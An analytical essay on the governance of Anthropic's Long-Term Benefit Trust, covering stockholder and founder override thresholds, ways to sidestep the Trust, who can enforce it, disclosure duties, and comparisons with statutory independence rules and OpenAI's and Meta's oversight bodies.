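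The case of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's supports having a failsafe. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports on a paper about the case by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven US states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its whole ice cream business.

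Fried concludes that guardians who are hard to remove may go too far and damage both the owner and their own cause. That is a fair warning, but the Unilever case is weaker evidence about the cost to investors. Gioino puts the fall in Unilever's market value at $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the boycotts began, but during that period, in January 2022, investors also drove down the share price in response to Unilever's attempt to buy a consumer health business from GSK.

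A more basic weakness of the failsafe is that stockholders can use it against good trustees as easily as bad ones. Suppose the trustees' directors hold back a very profitable model because it helps people make biological weapons. Nearly all stockholders might correctly agree that the trustees are costing them money, even though the trustees would be doing their job. Since a court can already remove trustees for misconduct, the override mainly adds a way to defeat trustees who have broken no rule. A narrower failsafe could have required an independent finding that the trustees had neglected the Trust's purpose.

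### Stein-Perlman's argument that the Trust may be powerless

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, made the best-known case against the stockholder override in 2024, when the trust agreement was still private. Anthropic had acknowledged that stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it hadn't published the size of the supermajority required. The public couldn't rule out that stockholders would take away the trustees' powers as soon as the trustees did something they disliked. Stein-Perlman added that stockholders might never need to hold a vote, because the threat of one could be enough to deter trustees from opposing them.

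Stein-Perlman also argued that Anthropic most likely withheld the percentage because the terms would look weak, since publishing it would have done the company almost no harm. Nor had Anthropic arranged for an outside auditor to read the agreement and publish an opinion. He accepted that some other group might need the power to step in if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately, but he objected that outsiders couldn't judge the terms.

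Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, said in 2024 that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so their stock would not count in any supermajority needed to rewrite the Trust's rules. The Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought, would not count either. This answered the fear that the two technology companies could abolish the Trust between them. But excluding those shares also gave more weight to everyone else's votes, including the founders'.

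Others replied that the thresholds were high. After reading the charter and trying to work out who owned what, Stein-Perlman tentatively came to think that the required supermajority was reasonable. He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and promise to announce major changes to the Trust promptly.

Anthropic met the first of those requests when it filed the agreement in October 2026, which largely answers the argument from secrecy. "Powerless" was also too strong, even with Stein-Perlman's "maybe", because an 85% vote is very hard to win without the founders. The worry about an unspoken threat remains more convincing, and it has become more serious now that executives hold a large part of the override vote.

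### What the 75% and 85% figures applied to

Under the older charter, which AI Lab Watch obtained from Delaware in 2024, stockholders could change the Trust's provisions without the trustees if a supermajority agreed. This required 75% of the voting power until November 2025 and 85% from then on. The increase came a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The count excluded the Trust's own Class T stock and non-voting preferred stock.

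Before November 2025, a 75% vote was only one of two ways to meet the requirement. The other depended on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock, which investors held. If the founders and their main investors agreed, they could have changed the Trust with much less than 75% of the total vote. People who cited the 75% figure as proof of strong protection in those years overstated how well the Trust was protected.

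The rule Mowshowitz describes resembles this alternative, with employees in place of investors. That is probably better for the trustees, since employees are more likely than investors to share their safety concerns. In both versions, however, the founders are one of the two groups whose agreement matters.

### Why conversion needs the Trust's consent but an override does not

Stockholders do not seem to have been able to override the Trust under the September 2026 charter, though some readers took the 75% and 85% figures to mean they could. The conversion clause that loops found in the charter required the Trust's consent, and no other clause let stockholders override the Trust.

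The two readings are compatible because they concern different acts. Converting the Trust's special share into an ordinary one requires the Trust's agreement because the Trust owns the share. An override changes the rules that bind the trustees who hold it. Similarly, nobody can sell a house held in trust without the trustee's signature, but a person with the power to amend the trust can appoint a trustee who will sign.

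Lawyers have a reason under Delaware law to put a stockholder override in the trust agreement. The Trust holds all the Class T stock, so it could use that class's separate vote to veto any charter amendment that cut its powers. The board also has to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, and the trustees elect most of the board. A trust agreement can avoid both obstacles, for example by letting a supermajority of stockholders replace the trustees or direct how they vote the Class T stock.

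The requirement for the Trust's consent therefore protects it mainly from people who can't meet the threshold in the trust agreement. Anyone who can meet it could first replace the trustees and then have the new ones consent.

### How many votes an override would take

If the agreement still uses a percentage of all voting power, stockholders' ability to change the Trust without the trustees depends mostly on whether the founders' Class F share counts. At a threshold of 85%, any group with more than 15% of the votes can block a change by withholding support. If the Class F share counts, all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the vote, so other Class A stockholders would need about 30% of the Class A shares to block a change.

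The founders would start with 50.1% of the votes. To reach 85%, they would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the remaining 49.9. To reach 75%, they would need 24.9 points, or about half.

Those sums treat all the remaining votes as belonging to other people, but the founders own Class A shares too. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder has about 240 million, and the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's public benefit fund make up about 5% of the company. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Subtracting the fund and the stakes that Zinner gives for Amazon and Google leaves about 11.3 billion Class A shares, and the founders hold about 15% of them. Other business partners hold some Class N stock, so the founders' percentage of Class A is probably a little higher.

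| Support the founders would need | 75% threshold | 85% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class F counts: share of all Class A votes | 50% | 70% |
| Class F counts: share of Class A votes owned by others | 41% | 65% |
| Class F does not count: share of Class A votes owned by others | 71% | 82% |

Low turnout could make an override much harder. The older threshold was a share of all voting power, so not voting had the same effect as voting no, and many small investors don't vote. If holders of only 80% of the Class A shares voted, the founders would need about 87% of the Class A votes cast to reach an 85% threshold with the Class F share, or about 62% to reach 75%.

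If the Class F share counts, the public could not override the Trust against the founders' wishes, because everyone but the founders has less than half of the votes combined. Investors who bought all 1.127 billion shares in the public offering would have about 5% of the general vote. Before the listing, critics had imagined that an activist investor could buy enough stock to abolish the Trust, install managers who cared only about profit, and sell once the price had risen. That plan now works only if the Class F share doesn't count. Even then, 85% of the Class A shares would cost more than $850 billion at the closing price on 20 November 2026, and the founders' own shares might be just enough to block the plan.

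The founders' pledged donations would cut their share of Class A to about 3%. But a count of their votes should also include shares they vote but don't own, such as the charity stock that Rijo found under Dario Amodei's control.

The failsafe was designed to protect investors from the trustees, but executives can now use it with their staff's support. When Gioino wrote in June 2026 that Wall Street could veto Anthropic's safety mission, the accepted view was still that an investor supermajority controlled the override. If the Class F share is included in the vote, or the founders' class votes separately, Wall Street can't use the override without the founders.

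### How the rule could have changed

If the override passed from investors to founders and employees in 2026, the 2023 design required the change to be approved either by the trustees and stockholders together or by a stockholder supermajority without the trustees. Anthropic asked stockholders in September to approve the new structure, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard, but either route could have been used to change the Trust's own rules.

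The trustees seem more likely to have consented than to have been overridden, since a supermajority vote to override them just before a listing would have been hard to keep quiet. If they did consent, they helped give the executives they oversee a way to overrule them. They may have had good reasons. Public stockholders would soon own a growing part of the company, and the trustees could sensibly have preferred that seven founders and a workforce have the power to overrule them, rather than hedge funds. Their reasons would be some of the best available evidence of how they understand their independence, and they could publish them in their next yearly commentary.

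The Trust's directors probably took part as well. The Class F share required a charter amendment, which the board had to approve. The board then had three Trust directors and three others, and Dario Amodei's interest in the new share should have barred him from casting his tie-breaking vote. Unless somebody abstained, at least one of the Trust's directors must have voted for the amendment.

### Going around the Trust

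People who couldn't win an override might try to make the Trust irrelevant. Without abolishing the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, Unilever gave away the rights they were trying to control and then got rid of the business. Anthropic's managers and stockholders would have four similar ways to do this.

A merger is the most direct way for stockholders to end the Trust without the trustees. If another company absorbed Anthropic, the merger agreement would decide what each class of stock received and could eliminate the Class T share. Delaware courts have held that a class's right to vote on charter amendments doesn't automatically extend to the same change made through a merger. Careful lawyers therefore require the class's approval for changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". If the listing charter lacks similar wording, the Trust might have no vote on a merger that eliminated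 its share, and the founders could approve the merger in the general vote by themselves.

Anthropic could also move its most important assets out of the company. Delaware requires a stockholder vote on a sale of all or substantially all of a corporation's assets, but the board can approve smaller deals without one. A licence that let another company run Anthropic's best model might count as a smaller deal, even though it would leave the trustees overseeing a company that no longer controlled its most dangerous product. The Trust has a right to advance notice of some model transfers, but this helps only if the directors it elects can act in time.

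Issuing stock is a weaker threat. Under the September charter, a simple majority of the board could issue authorised stock, although some issues triggered anti-dilution provisions if the director elected by preferred stockholders disagreed. New Class A shares can't reduce the number of directors the Trust elects, but they could change who owns the votes outside the founders' share, which matters if Class A votes count towards an override. If the public benefit fund sold its Class N shares to unaffiliated buyers, the effect would be the same, because the converted shares would make up about 7% of Class A. A bigger danger would be a new class of stock with its own board seats, or a larger board with no extra seats for the Trust. Anthropic writes in the registration statement that Class T directors will make up a majority of the authorised board, so the charter should prevent either change,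 but its wording needs checking.

Finally, Anthropic could leave Delaware. Until 2022 a Delaware corporation needed the consent of every stockholder to convert directly into a corporation of another state. It now needs only the board's approval and a majority of the outstanding voting stock, and Tesla used this route to move to Texas in 2024. After converting, Anthropic would have a new charter under the other state's law, and that charter could keep or omit the Class T share and its powers. Omitting them would end the Trust's role unless the present charter gives the Trust a vote on such a move.

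All these routes begin with a board vote, except an asset deal too small to need one. Four Class T directors voting together can block any route that needs a vote, so the trustees' best protection is to keep their seats filled. Zinner reports that filling one of the Trust's four seats requires a second approval. That requirement could also weaken the trustees' protection, because a director acceptable to the founders might not resist a merger they wanted.

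Gioino also reports that certain board decisions needed a supermajority under the pre-listing structure. If those decisions include mergers and the rule still applies after the listing, the trustees are safer than a simple count suggests. But the rule would also let the founders' three directors block decisions that the Trust's directors favoured.

### If the Class T share disappeared

The Class T share has no expiry date, unlike the founders' share. But Anthropic has planned for its loss, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to the Reuters article on KSL. A successful override, a conversion or a merger could each cause that loss.

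If the trustees lost their power to choose four of the directors, stockholders would fill those seats by general vote under Delaware's default rules, unless the charter provides otherwise.

| Special shares that remain | Who would elect the board |
| --- | --- |
| Class T and Class F | The Trust elects four directors and the founders three |
| Class T only | The Trust elects four and Class A stockholders three |
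| Class F only | The founders elect all seven |
| Neither | Class A stockholders elect all seven |

The founders therefore have the strongest reason to want the Trust gone, because they would gain the most if it lost its share while they still had theirs. Investors would get no more control than they have now. However, the founders also created the Trust and could have listed the company without it.

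The founders' departure would have the opposite effect. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. Whether the trustees could still be overridden then depends on what the trust agreement puts in place of the founders' part in the vote. If the override lapsed with the Class F share, nobody outside the Trust could overrule the trustees any longer, and the Trust would become much like the Ben & Jerry's board that Fried warns about. If the founders' part passed to Class A stockholders, Wall Street would regain the power it lost at the listing.

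Anthropic's directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions whoever held the Class T share, but those provisions offer limited protection. A holder with no commitment to the mission would choose most of the directors, who decide how to balance profit against the public's interests. Since 2020, Delaware has also let a public benefit corporation give up that status by an ordinary charter amendment. Unless Anthropic's charter requires more, stockholders with a majority of the votes could remove the public benefit purpose altogether if the board agreed.

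### Whether an override matters if nobody uses it

Nothing public suggests that stockholders have overruled the trustees. Fried, who calls the override a "kill switch", expects it to work without being used. He expects that "the guardians will back off" if stockholders strongly object to a plan, because trustees don't want to lose their positions. He thinks this makes Anthropic's arrangement workable, because trustees can push the company in a certain direction but not too far.

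Stein-Perlman described the same mechanism and regarded it as the problem. Fried and Stein-Perlman disagree less about how trustees will behave than about which mistake is worse. Fried is concerned about guardians who wreck a company and their own cause with it, while Stein-Perlman is concerned about guardians who see a real danger and don't act because the people who profit from it could remove them.

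Some sceptics argued that Amazon and Google were unlikely to have put billions into a company whose trustees might pause its work for a year unless somebody could stop the trustees. The investments are weak evidence of this. Investors often accept a real chance of losing everything if the likely gains are big enough, and Amazon and Google may have thought that a long pause was improbable.

How much the threat influences trustees depends on how risky it would be to carry out. The founders would be very unlikely to ask thousands of employees to vote against the Trust because they disliked one new director. The request would start a public argument about whether Anthropic's founders still believed in the safeguard they created, and they might lose. Trustees can therefore probably ignore the override when making ordinary appointments.

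The threat of an override is most believable after a decision to dismiss the chief executive or stop the company's most important model. The founders might think that Anthropic's survival was at stake, and employees with valuable shares might agree. These are also the rare, extreme cases for which Anthropic said it created the Trust, and in which the trustees' independence matters most.

Removing it would not make the trustees safe. Nobody had a formal right to overrule the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, but they gave way when nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. In Fried's reading, the directors lost both the decision and their influence over safety. Employees who are willing to quit can defeat trustees under any trust agreement, though giving those employees a vote makes it easier.

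The trustees' independence also depends on how quickly stockholders can override them. Weeks of notice and voting would give trustees time to explain their reasons to employees and perhaps win them over, but if the founders and employees can act by written consent over a weekend, trustees would have to expect to lose before anyone had heard their side. The trust agreement should show how much notice trustees get and whether an override can reverse a decision they have already made, such as the removal of a director.

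Trustees can also weaken the threat of an override. An override would force the founders to defend their position to their own staff and probably the public, which they avoid if a trustee backs down in private. If the trustees announced in advance that they would make the founders use the override on a serious safety question, the founders would have to take that into account each time they hinted at using it.

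## Who can enforce the Trust and what outsiders can check

If the trustees broke the Trust's rules, the company they oversee and some of its long-standing stockholders would have the clearest right to sue them. The public would have no right to sue and has to rely on what it can find out, which was very little before Anthropic's October 2026 filing.

### Enforcers in place of beneficiaries

Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust, so it has no beneficiary who can sue to enforce it. A state attorney general can sue on the public's behalf to enforce a charitable trust, but the Trust lacks that safeguard because it falls under section 3556 of Delaware's trust code, which covers non-charitable purpose trusts. It would struggle to qualify as a charity because its trustees must also weigh stockholders' financial interests.

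The statute fills the gap by letting a trust's founding document appoint enforcers. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trust agreement appoints the company and groups of stockholders who together own a large enough stake and have held it for long enough. Morley and colleagues don't give the required percentage or holding period, so readers need the agreement itself, Exhibit 99.1, for both.

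Even a low percentage threshold would exclude almost everyone. One percent of Anthropic is about 170 million shares, worth about $15 billion at the closing price on 20 November 2026. A holding period would also temporarily exclude people who first bought at the listing. Each founder has about 1.4%. Amazon and Google together own about 28%, and unless the agreement counts only voting stock, they may be able to sue the trustees even though they can't outvote them.

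An enforcer under this clause has to prove that the trustees broke a rule, whereas stockholders can override trustees who have done nothing wrong. A lawsuit could still put pressure on the trustees. If they elected directors who held back a profitable model, a large investor could accuse them of neglecting stockholders' returns. The claim would probably fail, but defending against it would cost money that the Trust doesn't have. Rijo lists an indemnification contract among the exhibits, but such contracts usually cover directors and officers, so trustees may need separate protection.

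The company is also an awkward enforcer, because its board or executives would have to decide to sue the trustees. Directors whom the trustees elected would be suing the people who can dismiss them, and executives would be suing the people who oversee them.

Fellow trustees may be better placed than investors to enforce the Trust, because they need no stock to seek a trustee's removal and are more likely to know what happened. Under section 3327 of Delaware's trust code, the Court of Chancery, which hears trust and company disputes without a jury, can remove a trustee for breach of trust at the request of another trustee or of whoever created the trust. The court can also act on its own initiative, but it would first have to hear of the problem.

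### Four breaches and their remedies

| Breach | Who could act | Document | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A trustee owns Anthropic shares | Fellow trustees, the company, qualifying stockholders | Trust agreement | Sale of the shares, loss of any profit, removal |
| The trustees ignore the Trust's purpose | The same people | Trust agreement | Removal, or an order to act |
| The company refuses to seat a director the trustees elected | The trustees, as holders of Class T stock | Charter | A ruling that the director holds the seat |
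| The company withholds information | The trustees | Contract on information and resources | An order to hand it over |

A brokerage statement would prove that a trustee owned shares, but finding out about them in the first place would be harder. Directors, senior officers and anyone with more than 10% of a listed class of stock must report their trades to the SEC, which is why the chief financial officer's sale in November is public. Trustees aren't in any of these groups, so one could buy Class A shares without reporting it to the SEC. Whether anyone found out would depend on the reporting duties in the trust agreement.

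Selling the shares wouldn't undo the trustee's past votes. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a director's election was valid, but the stockholder would have to persuade the court that a conflicted trustee's vote didn't count. That vote could decide the result because only four trustees are in office.

A claim that the trustees had ignored the Trust's purpose would be much harder to win, because that purpose leaves them wide discretion and courts rarely overrule trustees who used it honestly. Suing for damages would also make little sense, because the Trust has no obvious money to pay them with and Delaware lets a trust agreement protect trustees from liability for anything short of wilful misconduct.

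A court could more easily order trustees to do something they had plainly neglected, such as filling an empty board seat. But those who can sue may not want that order. The trustees took 15 months to fill their third seat, which left management with a friendlier board in the meantime, and no enforcer is known to have sued. The arrangement is therefore better suited to restraining trustees who do too much than to making inactive trustees act.

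The trustees have their strongest case when the company breaks its own charter. If Anthropic refused to recognise a director they had elected, they could sue under section 225 themselves, and the court usually hears these cases quickly. They could also ask the court to block a model transfer if the company hadn't given them the required notice. They would have to act before the transfer, because no court order can reliably recover every copy.

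If the directors listen to the trustees' advice and reject it, there is no breach to sue over.

### Suing over the balancing duty

Stockholders have a separate right to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law limits this right to plaintiffs who together own at least 2% of the company. For a listed company, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

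The listing therefore greatly reduced the stake needed to bring these suits. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost $30 billion. About 22,500 shares are now enough. A pension fund could easily own that many, as could 225 people with 100 shares each. The Trust doesn't qualify on its own, because it has one share with no claim on profits.

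Plaintiffs who can sue may still find it hard to win. Under section 365, directors meet the duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that studied the safety tests, took advice and then released a dangerous model would probably win. Owning Anthropic stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest under this rule. Charters also commonly protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions, so successful plaintiffs might get an order for the board to reconsider but no money.

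Under the same section, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the company's public purpose or are affected by its conduct. Someone injured by an Anthropic model might be able to sue under ordinary liability law, but couldn't sue the directors for giving public safety too little weight.

This limit is sensible because Anthropic's stated purpose is to benefit humanity, and without the limit almost anyone could challenge almost any decision. But the limit leaves stockholders to enforce a duty meant partly to protect other people from them. Some investors care enough about safety to sue over it, although most have more reason to complain that directors were too cautious.

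Investors can also sue if the registration statement misdescribes the Trust and they lose money as a result. They don't need to own $2 million in stock to do so, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. However, Anthropic described the Trust's independence there only as an intention, which would be hard to prove false. If investors won, the court would award them damages but wouldn't make the trustees more independent.

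### What the trustees can find out

The trustees' main right to information comes from their contract with Anthropic. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees may request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in order to protect confidential customer information, or to avoid expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and manifestly greater than the benefit to the Trust.

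The second exception favours the trustees, because it doesn't cover requests that are merely expensive or inconvenient. But the lawyers gave these two grounds as examples, so the contract may contain others. A broad exception for trade secrets or security could apply to much of the information trustees would need to judge a new model. The contract might also name someone to settle disputes. If it doesn't, trustees whose request was refused would have to give up, argue with management or sue.

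As stockholders, the trustees also have a statutory right to inspect certain company records, such as board minutes, for a proper purpose. The directors they elect have wider access, though confidentiality duties may limit what the directors can pass on.

Access to information is of little use without people to interpret it, especially while the Trust has no AI safety specialist. The contract's term "resources" could cover researchers and lawyers who work only for the Trust. Fontaine mentioned an "LTBT team" on joining, which might mean staff or just the other trustees. Anthropic's announcements give no staff numbers or budget for the Trust. If Anthropic employs the staff and sets their pay and promotions, they will have reason to avoid upsetting its managers, even though the trustees may own nothing in the company.

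The trustees would be in a stronger position with a fixed yearly budget that they could spend on outside experts without asking permission. They could then hire a lawyer for a dispute with Anthropic without first asking the company to pay for one. The budget would cost almost nothing for a company of Anthropic's size.

### What the Trust tells the public

As loops notes, the Trust doesn't have to make any public filings of its own. News about it usually appears in notices on Anthropic's website, such as the one on Bernanke. These notices include names and dates but not votes or disagreements.

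The closing commentary in Anthropic's October 2026 report is the Trust's best opportunity to speak in its own words. It follows the company's assessment of its own progress towards five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits widely. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei promises "an honest accounting" and doesn't expect readers to take the company's progress on faith. The trustees could help readers judge that progress by reporting whether they agreed with the assessment, what information they asked for and whether the company refused any of it.

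Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to stockholders on its public purpose only once every two years, and the company doesn't have to publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic has gone further by promising a yearly public report. But experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. A commentary that only discussed progress towards the company's five goals would be a much weaker check than one that questioned whether they were the right goals.

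### What securities law requires

Now that Anthropic is listed, it has four business days to announce that a director has joined or left, or that it has amended its charter. A notice about a new director should disclose any arrangement under which someone chose that person, so readers shouldn't have to work out who picked the next Class T director by elimination, the way loops did for Chris Liddell.

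Disclosure rules are stricter for directors than for trustees. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's policies and an executive knows the reason, Anthropic must describe the dispute and file any letter the director wrote about it. No specific rule requires the same when a trustee resigns. A trustee could therefore resign in protest, which is the most serious warning the Trust can give, and the public might see only a short notice thanking them for their service unless they chose to speak.

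It is unclear whether disclosure rules would cover trustee pay. Listed companies must disclose dealings above $120,000 in which a holder of more than 5% of any voting class has a material interest. The Trust holds all of Class T, so large payments to it should count. Payments to individual trustees might not, because securities lawyers often don't treat any one trustee as the owner of the shares when three or more trustees decide by majority vote. A grant to a trustee's charity might not count for the same reason.

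Anthropic's first annual report should be due by the end of March 2027 if its financial year is the calendar year. That report and the proxy statement for the next stockholder meeting will show who sits on the board and which directors the company considers independent. Anthropic doesn't have to explain in either document how the trustees reached their decisions.

### The campaign for the documents

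Critics spent more than two years asking for the trust agreement. In May 2024, Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to how little Anthropic had published. The company later listed its directors and trustees and explained why Matheny and Christiano had left. In a comment on the post, Stein-Perlman welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that the names were already known.

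In October 2026, loops argued that Anthropic should let the public see who controls its increasingly capable models because its charter says its purpose is to benefit humanity. loops wanted the trust and voting agreements disclosed immediately but thought a delay of a month or two for the listing was "not that bad".

Anthropic filed the trust agreement later that month, 37 months after it announced the Trust. The timing suggests that the listing prompted the filing more than the campaign did. Stein-Perlman had also asked Anthropic to promise to announce major changes to the Trust promptly, which securities law only partly requires. Anthropic must disclose a charter amendment by a clear deadline, but an amendment to the trust agreement might not become public until a later quarterly or annual report.

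The investors' rights agreement, which was also private when loops wrote, is now among the exhibits that Rijo describes. The voting agreement and the contract on information and resources still don't appear to be public. If the voting agreement is in force and binds the Trust, the other parties to the agreement could sue trustees who voted against its terms, and outsiders wouldn't know who those parties were.

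Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, as SEC rules allow for information that a company keeps confidential and considers immaterial. The missing details include the revenue targets tied to Google's funding. Without them, outsiders can't work out how much money Anthropic would lose if its directors delayed a model, and so can't judge how much pressure the directors would face to release it.

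## Independence by private design compared with independence by statute

US law defines independence for directors who supervise a listed company's accounts and for directors who supervise the managers of investment funds. Neither definition applies to Anthropic's trustees, whose independence depends on a contract and a charter that the company's lawyers drafted.

The rule on accounts comes from section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (15 U.S.C. § 78j-1). It governs the audit committee, the directors who hire and supervise the company's outside accountants. The rule on funds comes from the Investment Company Act of 1940. A mutual fund usually has no staff. A management firm sets it up, picks its investments and charges it a fee, while the fund's directors are supposed to bargain with that firm on the investors' behalf. At least 40% of those directors must not be "interested persons",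 people with certain ties to the fund or the firm. These independent directors' job is closer to the trustees', because they oversee a business they have no stake in for people who can't easily watch it themselves.

Two other technology companies have designed their own overseers. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company on terms agreed with two state attorneys general in 2025. Meta set up a Delaware trust in 2019 to fund the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts.

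| Question | Anthropic's Trust | Audit committees | Independent fund directors | OpenAI's foundation | Meta's trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What may overseers own? | No equity in Anthropic | Stock, as long as they don't control the company | Nothing issued by the management firm | The foundation itself received about 26% of the company | The trust holds money that Meta can't take back |
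| Who picks them? | The sitting trustees, after consulting Anthropic | The company's board, from among its members | Fund investors, usually from the independent directors' nominees | The foundation's board | Meta chose the first trustees |
| What can they do? | Elect four of seven directors | Hire and supervise the auditor | Refuse to renew the firm's contract | Appoint all the company's directors and halt a release | Fund a panel that can overrule Meta on single posts |
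| Who can undo it? | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Congress; the SEC can grant exemptions | Congress; the SEC can grant exemptions | The foundation and company, at the risk of a public lawsuit | Trustees, Meta and a corporate trustee, all agreeing |
| Who can enforce it? | The company, trustees and some stockholders | Nasdaq, by delisting, and the SEC | The SEC, and investors on fees | Two attorneys general | Private parties, in Delaware's courts |

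### A trustee under the audit committee test

Section 301 bars audit committee members from accepting "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. It also bars any "affiliated person" of the company from serving on the committee. Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), payments to a member's spouse, minor children or any child living at home count as payments to the member. So do fees to a law firm, bank or consultancy where the member is a partner or executive.

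Under the statute, the trustee in the earlier example, who runs a health charity in Boston and is married to an Anthropic engineer, could not sit on the audit committee, because the engineer's salary counts as a payment to the trustee. The SEC considered an exception for relatives in non-executive jobs but decided against it. It also refused to exempt trivial sums, because Congress had written "any", so even one dollar for extra research work would disqualify a committee member. Anthropic's public wording, by contrast, doesn't mention spouses and leaves it unclear whether a trustee may earn extra for such work.

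The test puts few limits on stock ownership. Shares are not a fee, so they matter only if they help make the owner an affiliate, which means someone who controls the company. The SEC presumes that people have no control if they are not executives and own less than 10% of each class of voting stock. Just under 10% of Anthropic's Class A stock would be worth about $100 billion. The SEC also wrote that a director with more than 10% might still not be an affiliate.

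This makes sense for an audit committee, which protects stockholders from false accounts. A member who owns stock loses money along with the other stockholders if the accounts are wrong. Trustees, however, have to weigh stockholders' returns against the public's interests, so a legislator who copied section 301 alone would let stockholders serve as trustees, which Anthropic's rule forbids.

Section 301 also leaves a gap for donations to charities. Enron, the energy company whose collapse in 2001 helped to prompt the Act, had paid one member of its audit committee $72,000 a year as a consultant. Another member ran a Texas cancer centre that had received large donations from Enron and its chairman. Section 301 would have disqualified the consultant but not the head of the cancer centre, because the SEC's list of indirect payments covers professional services and not gifts. For the same reason,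 a $10 million grant to the Boston charity would not count.

Nasdaq's definition of an independent director partly closes this gap. It excludes an executive of any organisation that received from the company, in the current year or any of the past three, more than $200,000 or 5% of the organisation's revenue, whichever is greater. A $10 million grant would exceed the limit unless the charity took in at least $200 million a year. However, the rule applies to directors, not trustees, and a grant from a fund with its own legal identity might not count as the company's payment. Charities can also get money without the company's leaders choosing them. Rijo lists a donation-matching contract among Anthropic's exhibits, and matching schemes usually follow employees' choices.

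The trustees may fail the test for affiliates because of the same power over the board that makes them useful, even if they have no financial stake in Anthropic. The SEC defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through voting stock, a contract or some other means. The Trust's power over the board, which already makes Anthropic a "controlled company" on Nasdaq, probably makes the Trust an affiliate. Its trustees may be affiliates too, although the SEC's list of people who automatically share that status doesn't mention trustees.

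Class T directors shouldn't have this problem. The SEC had proposed to disqualify an affiliate's "designees", but it dropped the word after commenters pointed out that a controlling stockholder elects every director. It kept a warning that an affiliate can't evade the rule through a representative who acts on its orders. That warning shouldn't apply to Class T directors, because the Trust's trustees elect them but can't instruct them.

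### A trustee under the fund directors' test

Applying the Investment Company Act by analogy means treating Anthropic as the management firm. Anyone who knowingly has a direct or indirect interest in the firm's securities, even a single share, would then not count as independent. Notes are also securities, so a trustee who had lent Anthropic money by buying its notes would fail this test but pass a rule against holding equity.

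The SEC has since made an exception for directors who own shares in broad index funds. The Boston trustee's fund would therefore be harmless, a sensible result in a case that Anthropic's wording doesn't address. The marriage would still be disqualifying. Under the U.S. Code, an employee is an "affiliated person" of the employer, and the close relatives of a firm's affiliated persons are interested persons. These relatives include parents, siblings, children and children's spouses. A trustee whose sister worked at Anthropic would have to leave, even if the sister held a junior job and the two were estranged.

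The Act also lets the SEC deal with ties that its drafters did not foresee. The SEC can issue an order declaring a person interested because of a material business or professional relationship with the firm or its chief executive since the start of the firm's last two complete financial years. That might cover a large grant to a trustee's employer, though somebody would have to bring it to the SEC's attention.

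If a new statute copied the definition word for word, however, it would disqualify all of Anthropic's trustees. The definition treats a person as interested if they hold the firm's securities as a trustee for someone else, and the trustees hold the Class T share. The statute would have to exempt stock that carries voting rights but no financial rights.

The definition of a director in *15 USC 80a2* is more useful to copy. It covers anyone who performs a director's functions, including the trustees of a fund set up as a common-law trust, which is also the legal form of Anthropic's Trust. A company therefore can't avoid the Investment Company Act by giving its directors another title. Sarbanes-Oxley covers only members of the board, so section 301 wouldn't apply to oversight that a company moved to a separate body.

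Neither definition would have stopped Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from leaving the Trust for a senior job at Anthropic, because both concern people's ties while they serve. The nearest model for restricting such moves is a rule on auditors in the same part of the U.S. Code. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year. Congress evidently thought that auditors might be lenient with a future employer. The lead audit partner must also leave the audit after five years, whereas Anthropic has announced no limit on how long trustees may serve.

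### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets on the public's behalf. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, it needed Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, not to oppose the plan in court. In October 2025 Jennings issued a statement of no objection and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding, both in return for commitments on how the company would be run.

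OpenAI's foundation kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the new corporation. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safety measures, including stopping the release of a model that would otherwise be allowed. On questions of safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' returns. Anthropic's trustees have no such power over releases, and their purpose includes weighing stockholders' interests along with everyone else's.

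OpenAI had already created the committee in 2024 and given it authority to delay releases, but the company's board could then change that internal arrangement at will. Since October 2025, scrapping it would break a commitment to two public officials. Both companies' designs were private at first, but these officials now have a reason to enforce OpenAI's design and can go to court to do so.

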